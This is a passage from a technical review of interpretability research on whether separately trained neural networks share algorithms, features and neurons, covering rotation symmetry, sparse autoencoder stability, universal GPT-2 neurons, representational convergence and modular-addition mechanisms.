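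Position was less consistent. In the six-layer Pythia-14M, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and heads in later layers attended less to the previous token on average.

Trott is clear that attention patterns do not establish function. They show where a head gets its information, but not what the network does with it. A head could always attend to the previous token and still write something that no later layer uses. To rule that out, researchers would have to intervene, for instance by ablating the head.

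### Behaviour, algorithm and implementation

Two circuits with the same function may carry it out differently. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing such systems, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it follows a series of steps, such as starting from the rightmost column and carrying. The implementation level is the physical device, such as gears or a silicon chip. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), much of the confusion about universality comes from comparing models without separating such levels.

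*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses a task in which different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. A network has to decide whether a list of n numbers contains each number from 1 to n exactly once. One method is to sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, n. Another is to check only for duplicates. The two methods always agree if every entry is between 1 and n, because a list of n such numbers without duplicates must contain them all.

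The two methods can disagree outside that range. With n = 3, the first method sorts the list 1, 4, 2 into 1, 2, 4 and rejects it, while the second finds no duplicates and accepts it. Nobody could have predicted this difference by testing the methods on lists within that range, however many they tried.

Sun and Toneva devised a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without describing that algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. Then they check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are closer if a linear map converts one into the other with less error. The score is 1 if the variant is closer only about half the time, as expected when the two networks share an algorithm, and 0 if the variant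 is always closer.

The team built six solutions to the list task by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Networks with the same solution scored high. Different sorting solutions averaged 0.43 against each other, while sorting and counting solutions averaged 0.01. The team also tested language models on working out who receives the drink in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family (OpenAI's models from 2019), but only 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier studies that had found different circuits in the two families. The team relied on those studies to know which parts it could safely alter, so the test still requires researchers to find a circuit, though they don't have to interpret it.

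The score of 0.43 raises the question of whether sorting a list in ascending order is the same algorithm as sorting it in descending order. No measurement can settle this, because the answer depends on how finely one describes an algorithm. If an entire network counts as one step, any two networks with the same outputs share an algorithm, but if every neuron's calculation counts as a step, hardly any two trained networks do. Sun and Toneva argue that a useful comparison has to fix a level of description first. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose that researchers treat the right level as something to discover, because networks may share an algorithm even when different heads or neurons carry it out.

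### Relabelling and rotation

Some differences in implementation make no difference to anything a network computes. Reordering the neurons in a layer is the simplest example. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, list others:

- The heads in a layer can swap places.
- One head can become two with the same attention pattern, one writing 30 percent of the original output and the other 70 percent, so even the number of heads isn't fixed.
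- The separate weight matrices inside a head can change as long as two of their products stay the same, one governing where the head attends and the other what it writes.
- The whole residual stream can rotate.

Rotation causes the most trouble when researchers compare features, as an example with two dimensions shows. Suppose that the residual stream of network A has only two coordinates, with one feature along each axis. An input with the first feature at strength 2 and the second at strength 1 produces the activation (2, 1). Network B is a copy of A whose stream has turned by about 53 degrees:

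(x, y) → (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y)

The same input now produces (0.4, 2.2). The first feature's direction has rotated from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), and the weights that read it have rotated in the same way. Applying them gives 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 = 2, the correct strength. The two networks therefore give the same output for every input.

Comparing A and B coordinate by coordinate would not reveal this. In A, the first coordinate responds only to the first feature. In B, it rises with the first feature and falls with the second, so it looks polysemantic. When copied from A into B, a detector for the first feature reads 0.4 instead of 2.

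*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that a complete transformer's output stays the same if all the weights that write to its residual stream apply a rotation and all the weights that read from it undo that rotation. This works when the rescaling step between layers is RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its length, because rotation doesn't change length. Researchers can first convert transformers that use LayerNorm, the other common rescaling step, into this form.

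Rotation doesn't preserve what the neurons inside an MLP block compute, because their nonlinear function acts on each one separately. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). The rotation above turns (1, −1) into (1.4, 0.2), which a ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Researchers therefore need to allow for reordering when they compare MLP neurons across networks, and also for rotation when they compare directions in the residual stream.

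Relabelling of this kind seems to explain much of the difference between separately trained networks. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the neurons of one image classifier to match another's and could then blend the two sets of weights without increasing error, though they also found a case where this fails. Reordering alone often isn't enough for transformers, but with the wider set of changes, Theus and colleagues could blend separately trained vision transformers, and separately trained GPT-2 models, with little or no increase in error.

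A trained network works equally well in any rotation, but its training depends on the axes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model reached extreme values, which would not happen if features pointed in random directions. Rotating the trained model barely affected its performance. The researchers suspected that the training algorithm, Adam, caused the extreme values because it scales the update to each weight separately.

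In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) tested Adam's effect more directly, inside attention heads. Singh made copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation within each head, so they computed the same function at the start. The copies remained equivalent under ordinary gradient descent. Under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end of training they performed different computations. The weight products that determine where the heads attend differed by 56 percent.

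### How much rotation explains

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that trained transformers with the same architecture compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a random rotation. McCann calls this polymorphism and tested it on a toy transformer with 104,448 parameters, trained to check sequences of three types of bracket, and on nine seeds of Pythia-70M.

The main test used a sparse autoencoder trained on one seed to reconstruct another seed's activations. McCann scored the results by explained variance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. Without correction, the scores were negative throughout the interior of the toy network and from the third layer of Pythia onward. McCann then ran one batch of inputs through both networks and calculated the rotation that best matched their activations. Applying this rotation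 raised the scores to between 0.97 and 0.99 in the toy network and between 0.85 and 0.99 in Pythia. The rotations looked random, since their average distance from no rotation was 31.99 and random rotations in 512 dimensions would give 32.00.

This recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. McCann also gave the toy network's autoencoder noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the autoencoder scored between 0.94 and 0.98. An autoencoder that reconstructs noise this well would probably reconstruct any activations with roughly the right distribution, whether or not they contained the same features.

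Comparing when individual features activate is more informative. Across Pythia seeds, the average feature correlation was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. In the toy model, the range rose from 0.03–0.51 to 0.27–0.74, while a network compared with itself scored at least 0.96. Rotation restores part of the correspondence, but a large part is still missing.

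Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotation. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia seed, at least 99 percent of the dictionary directions in the middle layers had a close counterpart in the other seed, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 before any rotation was applied. In 512 dimensions, a random rotation should leave a direction almost perpendicular to its original one. McCann's explanation is that the autoencoders' output directions agree while their input sides operate in a rotated frame, but the output directions also have to add up to the rotated activations. Another possible explanation, though only a guess, is that all the autoencoders started from the same random directions and moved little in training, in which case they would match regardless of what the networks had learned.

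The toy networks also differed in their individual components. Three of the four pairs produced nearly identical outputs when their input and output weights were fixed to be identical, but McCann could not align their internal weights, even after searching over reorderings and rotations. Some of the mismatch came from heads that the networks hardly used, since training does nothing to make the weights of such heads converge. The components that mattered also differed. When McCann neutralized ten components one at a time, the effects in one seed correlated with those in the others at only 0.52 to 0.69, so a datasheet for one network would have been a mediocre guide to how much each component mattered in another.

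McCann concludes that, once researchers correct for rotation, tools that work on activations should transfer between networks better than tools that work on weights or single components. Activation tools include sparse autoencoders, probes (small classifiers that read a property from activations) and steering vectors (directions that researchers add to activations to change behaviour). The autoencoder results fit this prediction. The steering experiments don't really test it, because McCann applied the vectors to networks trained from other random seeds without rotating them. The unrotated vectors had the wrong effects in Pythia, which shows that some correction is needed but not that rotation is the right one. McCann leaves models above 10 billion parameters for future work.

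### Replacing a part and predicting its behaviour

An engineer can replace one part with another only if their connections match. Networks A and B in the two-dimensional example compute the same things, but a detector moved from one to the other fails unless an adapter rotates the activations back. In model stitching, researchers similarly use a small trained adapter to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. According to *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), image classifiers that differ only in random initialization can be joined at any layer with little loss of accuracy.

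A successful replacement doesn't show that the two parts work the same way. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together classifiers with very different biases. They also stitched models trained for other tasks on other kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that such results occur because ordinary stitching doesn't account for which input changes each model ignores. For example, one network might recognize cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. An adapter could make them compatible on ordinary photographs, but only the first would recognize a cow on a beach.

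Predicting what a network will do depends less on how its parts connect. Someone who knows that a network sorts its list can predict how it will handle 1, 4, 2 without knowing which head makes the comparison or how the residual stream is oriented. But the two parts also have to fail under the same conditions, and a shared algorithm doesn't guarantee that. In the 10-volt divider, a quarter-watt resistor and a two-watt resistor of 10 kΩ are interchangeable. On a 200-volt supply, only the quarter-watt one overheats, although both obey Ohm's law until then. Similarly, two networks could both sort their lists but make mistakes on different ones, for instance if one confuses neighbouring numbers when a list gets long. Researchers would find this out only by testing both networks until they fail.

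## Whether the same features and neurons recur

Neurons are the easiest parts to compare across networks because researchers can run the same inputs through two networks and look for pairs of neurons that respond to the same ones, without knowing what either neuron represents. When Li and colleagues did this with image classifiers in 2015, many neurons had no good match, especially in the deeper layers. Researchers have since made similar comparisons of neurons in language models, features extracted by SAEs, and whole layers.

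### Neurons in separately trained GPT-2 models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied two sizes of GPT-2. For each size, they compared five replications that differed only in their random seed. They recorded every neuron's activations over 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one network, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

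With tens of thousands of candidates, a neuron will have a fairly good match somewhere just by luck. The team therefore repeated the search after replacing each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them. The mixtures carry roughly the same information, but no single mixture has a special role. The score for a neuron was

excess correlation = average of (best match among real neurons − best match among mixtures)

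taken over the four other networks. If a neuron's best matches average 0.8 among real neurons and 0.2 among mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.6. The team called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5, although they acknowledged that no principle fixes the threshold.

About 1.3 percent of neurons passed in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and in Pythia-160M, compared with 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons, but Pythia-160M has the same depth and width as GPT-2 small, so size can't be the whole explanation. They chose networks with the same architecture and training data because these were the most favourable conditions for finding matches. Networks that differ in more than their seed would presumably have fewer matches.

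The test finds only features that have their own neuron in every network, so, as in Li and colleagues' study, a low score doesn't mean that the other networks lack the information.

The neurons that passed tended to have good matches in all four networks. They were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to a single feature, whereas the activations of other neurons followed something close to a bell curve. Many of the universal neurons fell into families:

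- The most common respond to one particular word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers.
- Some respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. The team found these for 18 of the 26 letters.
- Others respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, or to grammatical properties such as negation and plurals.
- A large group responds to topics, such as medicine or places in Canada.

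The team also classified neurons by their effects on the output. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons lower it. In all five GPT-2 medium models, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, but suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. Five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. This pattern may be more useful for extrapolation than the matched pairs, because it held across two model families and a wide range of sizes. A researcher can use it to predict roughly where a kind of neuron will appear in a new model, but not which neuron it will be.

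The team had causal evidence for one rare type of neuron. When they forced a neuron of this type in the last layer of GPT-2 medium to take large values, the model's predictions became less certain, while the ranking of the correct token hardly changed. The neuron enlarges the residual stream vector just before the final rescaling step, which then shrinks everything else in the vector. GPT-2 small had a similar neuron. But in some cases raising the neuron's activation made predictions more certain, so the team suspected that the full mechanism is more complicated.

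Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the same five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens of text. They compared networks two at a time, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. They found that 4.74 percent of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through training, 5.56 percent at the halfway point and 5.71 percent at three quarters. Most of these neurons had therefore appeared before the first measurement, but their measurements don't show exactly when.

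The threshold mattered much more than the training time. At three quarters of training, 11.33 percent of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, and 2.41 percent passed one of 0.6. Any reported percentage of universal neurons depends heavily on the threshold.

More than 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one point in training were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90 percent were. When Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero, the model's predictions changed substantially, while doing the same to non-universal neurons had little effect. Universal neurons in the first layer mattered most, which fits the earlier finding that many universal neurons in early layers identify words, since every later layer depends on that information.

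The comparison with non-universal neurons is hard to interpret. The paper describes the controls as all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94 percent of the total. It would be very surprising if a model could lose that many neurons and still predict almost as well, so the controls were probably a smaller group, but the paper doesn't give its size. The experiment shows that universal neurons matter to the model, but not how much more they matter than the same number of other neurons.

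### Features in different language models

If superposition spreads most features over several neurons, comparing neurons will miss most of what two networks share, and comparing SAE features should work better. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched SAE features across models of different sizes and versions, including Pythia, Gemma and Llama 3 models.

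They first paired each feature in one model with the feature in the other model whose activations on the same text correlated most with its own. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose two features had no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. Typically about 20 percent of the pairs remained, though the share ranged from roughly 10 to 30 percent.

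For the surviving pairs, the team tested whether the features were arranged the same way in both models. For example, if the features for "king" and "queen" point in similar directions in one model, they should do so in the other. One measure, RSA, computes the distance between every two features within each model and correlates the two sets of distances. Another, SVCCA, finds combinations of coordinates in one model that correlate with combinations in the other. Neither score changes if one model's residual stream is rotated relative to the other's.

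The middle layers were the most similar. Between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the team paired the same features at random. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairing. Features for particular topics also had similar arrangements. For emotions, the SVCCA score between two Pythia models was 0.83, against 0.15 after shuffling. Countries scored 0.72 against 0.14 between the same Pythia models. Between two Gemma models, countries scored only 0.39 against 0.17, and that difference was not statistically significant.

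These scores describe only the pairs that passed the filters, which required correlated activations and a shared word. They show that when two models have features for the same words, those features tend to be arranged similarly, but they don't measure how many features the models share. In the comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, only 7 percent of pairs passed the filters, and the SVCCA score was 0.3.

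The rejected pairs don't settle this either, because they may reflect flaws in the SAEs rather than differences between the models. To tell which, researchers need to know how often an SAE misses a feature that the model has.

### When the instruments disagree

SAEs are used to measure a network's features, and the simplest way to check a measurement is to repeat it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order, so the two differed only in their random initialization.

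Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to find the best overall one-to-one pairing of the two SAEs' features, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) By this standard, the two shared 42 percent of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent.

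All the SAEs were trained on the same language model, so differences between models cannot explain this disagreement. Even with nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero as more SAEs were added.

Some of the unmatched features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE can therefore miss features that researchers would have wanted to find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a network's activations but not a complete list of the features the network uses.

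*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports much lower agreement, between 1.1 and 3.9 percent, for SAEs trained with different seeds on the same Gemma or Llama model. It counts two features as a match only if each is the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. The gap more likely comes from the design and training of the SAEs than from this rule, since Paulo and Belrose's result hardly changed when they switched to a simpler matching rule.

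#### Stable features and shared subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of SAE design directly. In their main experiment they trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the initialization. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent.

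Most of the SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep the k largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero. The team also tried ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations, and JumpReLU SAEs, in which each feature has its own learned activation threshold. The table gives some results for the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features in each SAE.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
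|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The stable share ranges from about half to four fifths for the same layer of the same network. Choosing the ReLU type gives a high stable share but a less accurate reconstruction. Longer training also increases the stable share, but in the main TopK setting the unstable share levelled off at around 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

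Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different SAEs, taken as a group, occupied much the same part of activation space, even though the individual directions differed. To see how this could happen, they trained SAEs on mixtures of 100 synthetic features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. Every SAE also found the plane, but the directions it learned there varied from seed to seed, so the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

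This may explain much of the instability in real SAEs, although the team doesn't claim it explains all of it. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than that from the toy example. The unstable features in GPT-2 spanned an effective 59 to 65 percent of the available dimensions, compared with 2 out of 32 in the toy example. Even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 percent of the variation in an unrelated set of directions, so some of the overlap would occur by chance.

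#### Sparsity and training length

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on a layer of Pythia-70M with three seeds at each of three values of k. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. After 1 billion tokens, 64.2 percent of features were stable at k = 64, 55.7 percent at k = 128 and 3.4 percent at k = 256.

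The collapse at k = 256 is partly due to dead features, since 69 percent of the SAE's features never activated. But only about 16 percent of the live features were stable. The layer has 512 dimensions, so an SAE that can use 256 directions for every token is barely constrained to be sparse, and many different dictionaries would do about equally well.

Training length mattered at the lower values of k. At k = 64, among features that matched in either both other SAEs or neither, the stable share rose from 15 percent after 50 million tokens to 76 percent after 1 billion. An undertrained SAE can make a network appear to have few reproducible features.

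Lim and colleagues also checked whether features with matching directions behaved alike. At k = 64 and k = 128, the activations of a stable feature and its partner had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the next closest feature was at most 0.03. The matched features therefore responded to the same tokens. But the training data was in the same order for all the SAEs, which probably made their features easier to match.

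The team could partly predict which features are stable from a single SAE. The best single predictor was whether a feature's direction had close neighbours in the dictionary. Features with close neighbours were more stable, although the team had expected every SAE to find the isolated ones. A classifier that used this and five other properties, trained on Pythia-70M, worked almost as well on Pythia-410M as one trained on data from Pythia-410M itself. Researchers could use such a classifier to decide which features to look for in a second network without training dozens of SAEs on the first.

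#### Separating SAE error from network differences

When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, yet an automatic system could still write explanations for the features that scored well. A plausible label is therefore poor evidence that a feature comes from anything the network has learned, and stability is a better check.

The repeatability of SAEs limits how closely two networks can appear to match. In the main GPT-2 experiment, a feature from one SAE reappeared in another about 75 percent of the time on average. With SAEs this repeatable, even two identical networks would match on only about 75 percent of their features. If researchers compared two different networks and found matches for 60 percent of the features, that would be 80 percent of the highest possible score, and they could not conclude that the second network lacks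 the other 40 percent.

SAEs can also make features look more alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose point to an earlier study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. All the SAEs in the collection it used had started from the same random seed, so the matches may have depended on that shared starting point.

McCann avoided some of these problems by applying a single SAE to two Pythia seeds. The features matched only partly, even after correction for rotation. This suggests that the networks themselves also differ, although an imperfect rotation could also cause the mismatch.

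### Whole representations

Researchers can avoid having to find individual features by comparing how entire layers represent a set of inputs. The best-known claim based on such comparisons is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations become more alike, even between image and text networks, because they all approach a common statistical model of reality.

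The evidence for this philosophical idea is a set of measurements, which Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* using 1,024 images and their accompanying texts from Wikipedia. A vision model processed each image and a language model processed the text. They used several families and sizes of each kind of model, which gave 204 pairs.

Mutual nearest neighbours, one of the local measures, finds the ten images closest to a given image in the vision model and the ten texts closest to the text paired with that image in the language model. If three of the ten correspond, the item scores 0.3. CKA, one of the global measures, compares the complete tables of similarities between all 1,024 items. In the original measurements, both kinds of score rose as the models became more capable.

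#### Correcting for size

Gröger and colleagues show that larger models can get higher scores without being more alike. One cause is width. Suppose two representations have d₁ and d₂ dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and have nothing to do with each other. With n samples, the expected sum of their squared covariances is still

d₁ × d₂ / (n − 1)

because each pair of dimensions will covary slightly by chance. After CKA's normalization, the score for unrelated representations grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of samples. Chance agreement between lists of ten nearest neighbours is 10/1,023, or about 1 percent, however wide the models are.

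Depth is the other cause, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Comparing two 12-layer models gives 144 chances of a high score, while comparing two 40-layer models gives 1,600.

To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the texts so that they no longer belonged to the images, and repeated the whole procedure many times, including the choice of the best layers. They took the score that only 5 percent of the shuffled runs exceeded as a threshold t, and rescaled the real score s:

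corrected score = (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t

With a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25, for instance, the corrected score is 0.15/0.75 = 0.20.

After this correction, the correlation between the global scores and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, another global measure. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. As models improve, their representations therefore seem to become more similar in which items are close to each other. They didn't match in how close those items are, since a version of CKA that is sensitive to small distances showed no alignment after correction.

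The falling correlations show that global similarity hardly increased with capability from smaller to larger models once the team had removed the advantage of size. The models could still have had something globally in common.

#### Which relations models share

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that the local and global measures in this comparison differed in more than scope. The local measure used only the identity of an item's neighbours, while the global ones used numerical similarities or distances. They therefore built a global measure that does not compare numerical distances. For each model, it connects all 1,024 items into a minimum spanning tree, the network with the shortest total length of links, and then counts how many of the 1,023 links two models share.

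After the same correction, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with capability. You et al. conclude that models converge globally as well as locally in which items they relate. But a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are necessarily local. This probably explains part of the 0.968 correlation between their global measure and mutual nearest neighbours.

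Their results on distances are more informative. They gave each shared link a weight that fell as the two models disagreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(length in model A / length in model B)| / τ)

The lengths are relative to a typical large distance in each model. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. A link 10 percent longer in one model than in the other has a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost 0 when τ is 0.01. Averaged over all pairs of models, the corrected global score kept 83 percent of its original value at τ = 1, 35 percent at τ = 0.1 and 5.5 percent at τ = 0.01. The local score fell almost as fast. The rise with capability also weakened as the test became stricter.

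So different models group items in fairly similar ways, but the distances between items are much less consistent. Someone who had studied one capable model might predict that another will group two texts together, but could say little about how far apart it will place them. An engineer using standardized components would need to predict both. Two networks can also place the same items near each other but compute their positions in different ways, so similar groupings don't imply that the networks share parts.

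#### Dimensions shared by 162 vision models

A third approach breaks whole representations into parts that researchers can describe and match. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, applied it to 162 vision models that differ in architecture, training task and dataset. They ran 22,248 photographs of everyday objects through each model and calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs in its second-to-last layer. They then approximated each model's table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Every photograph has a value of zero or more on each dimension, so a dimension might have high values for pictures of animals and zeros for almost everything else.

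The values refer to the same photographs in every model, so the team could compare dimensions without aligning the models' internal coordinates. They matched the dimensions of each pair of models one to one and scored each match's similarity from 0 to 1, after subtracting the agreement expected from shuffled photographs. A dimension's universality is its average score over all the other models.

The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores between 0.0003 and 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model agreed at a median of 0.84, so the most universal dimension reached 64 percent of that ceiling. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored near the bottom of the scale, which shows that training creates the shared dimensions, rather than the photographs or the method of analysis. The ranking of dimensions held up fairly well when the team left out entire families of models.

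Universality was not reliably related to a model's size or accuracy, and architecture made no significant difference among models trained on the same data. The training task had a clearer effect. The team examined 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, such as recognizing objects, estimating depth and removing noise. All had low universality, though those trained on the most semantic tasks scored highest. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the sample consists mostly of models built for purposes that people find useful. The shared dimensions may be less common in networks with unusual goals.

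### What a catalogue of universal features would cover

A catalogue of universal parts would cover only a small share of a model's neurons and features. It would include a few percent of the neurons in GPT-2, and different thresholds could halve or double that figure. For SAE features, the closest estimate is about a fifth, the share that passed Lan and colleagues' filters. The true figure could be higher, because SAEs miss features, or lower for models that are less closely related.

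A small part of a network could still account for most of its behavior. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this for stable SAE features in GPT-2 by removing features from the SAE's reconstruction and inserting the result back into the model. Because stable features activate more often, the team removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable features often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. A catalogue of features could omit the unstable ones and lose little of what the SAE captures, but even a complete catalogue would miss the roughly 10% of the variance that the SAE doesn't reconstruct.

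A feature that many SAEs find in one network may not exist in another. In a comparison across networks, Mahner and colleagues measured each dimension's importance by removing it and checking how much worse the remaining dimensions reproduced the model's similarities between objects. Across all 8,100 dimensions, the correlation between universality and importance was 0.01. Dimensions found in only one model contributed as much to its similarity structure as those it shared with others, so a catalogue of shared dimensions would omit much of how each model represents objects.

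The features missing from the catalogue would also be the hardest to understand. Mahner and colleagues asked people to describe what the top images for a dimension had in common. The participants found no clear pattern in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal. Most of the universal dimensions represented recognizable kinds of objects. Researchers who test their catalogue on features they can name would therefore tend to overestimate its coverage.

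These findings already help researchers predict what they will find in a new language model of a familiar type, such as neurons for particular words and letters in the early layers and suppression neurons near the end. An engineer would also want to know how each part affects the rest of the network, but most of these studies matched parts by what they respond to. As Lim and colleagues note, two features that activate on the same tokens may still play different causal roles.

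## Modular addition: one task and several reported mechanisms

Two networks can represent similar things and still calculate differently. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock, p = 12, so 10 + 4 = 2 because four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. A network receives two numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1, scores every candidate answer c, and outputs the one with the highest score.

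The task is small enough that researchers can test a trained network on every possible input. With p = 59, there are only 59² = 3,481 pairs. Most of the networks in these studies answer every input correctly, but they can differ in how they compute the answers and in how close they come to making a mistake.

### The Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo p = 113, using 30 percent of the pairs. The networks soon memorized those pairs but needed about 10,000 passes through the data to answer the rest correctly, a delay known as grokking. The team then worked out the three-step method the networks had learned, which later papers call the Clock.

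1. The network places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. It adds the two angles. With θ = 2πk/p, the standard identities are cos θ(a + b) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb and sin θ(a + b) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb.
3. It compares the total with the angle of each candidate c, using cos θ(a + b − c) = cos θ(a + b) cos θc + sin θ(a + b) sin θc.

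The score for c is therefore proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is largest when c equals a + b, give or take a multiple of p. Take p = 5, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4. The correct answer is 2, and its score is cos 0 = 1. Candidates 1 and 3 are one step away on the circle and score cos 72° = 0.309, while 0 and 4 are two steps away and score cos 144° = −0.809. The margin, meaning the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one, is 0.691. It is the same for every pair of inputs.

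With p = 113, a single circle would give a margin of only 1 − cos(2π/113), or 0.0015. The network gets a larger margin by adding the scores from several circles with different frequencies. Each frequency puts different numbers next to each other, so a wrong answer that scores well on one circle usually scores badly on another. In the small example, adding a second circle with k = 2 raises the margin from 0.691 to 2.5.

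The main network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosine formulas accounted for 95 percent of the variation in its scores. Removing these five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the others slightly improved it. The team got broadly consistent results with other network depths, amounts of training data and primes p.

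### The Pizza

Step 2 of the Clock multiplies a value from one input by a value from the other. Attention can do this because the proportions in which a head mixes information depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers with p = 59 and replaced the attention in some of them with fixed, equal weights. The networks with fixed weights still learned the task, but by a different method, which the team named the Pizza.

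The Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but then it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

cos(πk(a − b)/p) × (cos(πk(a + b)/p), sin(πk(a + b)/p))

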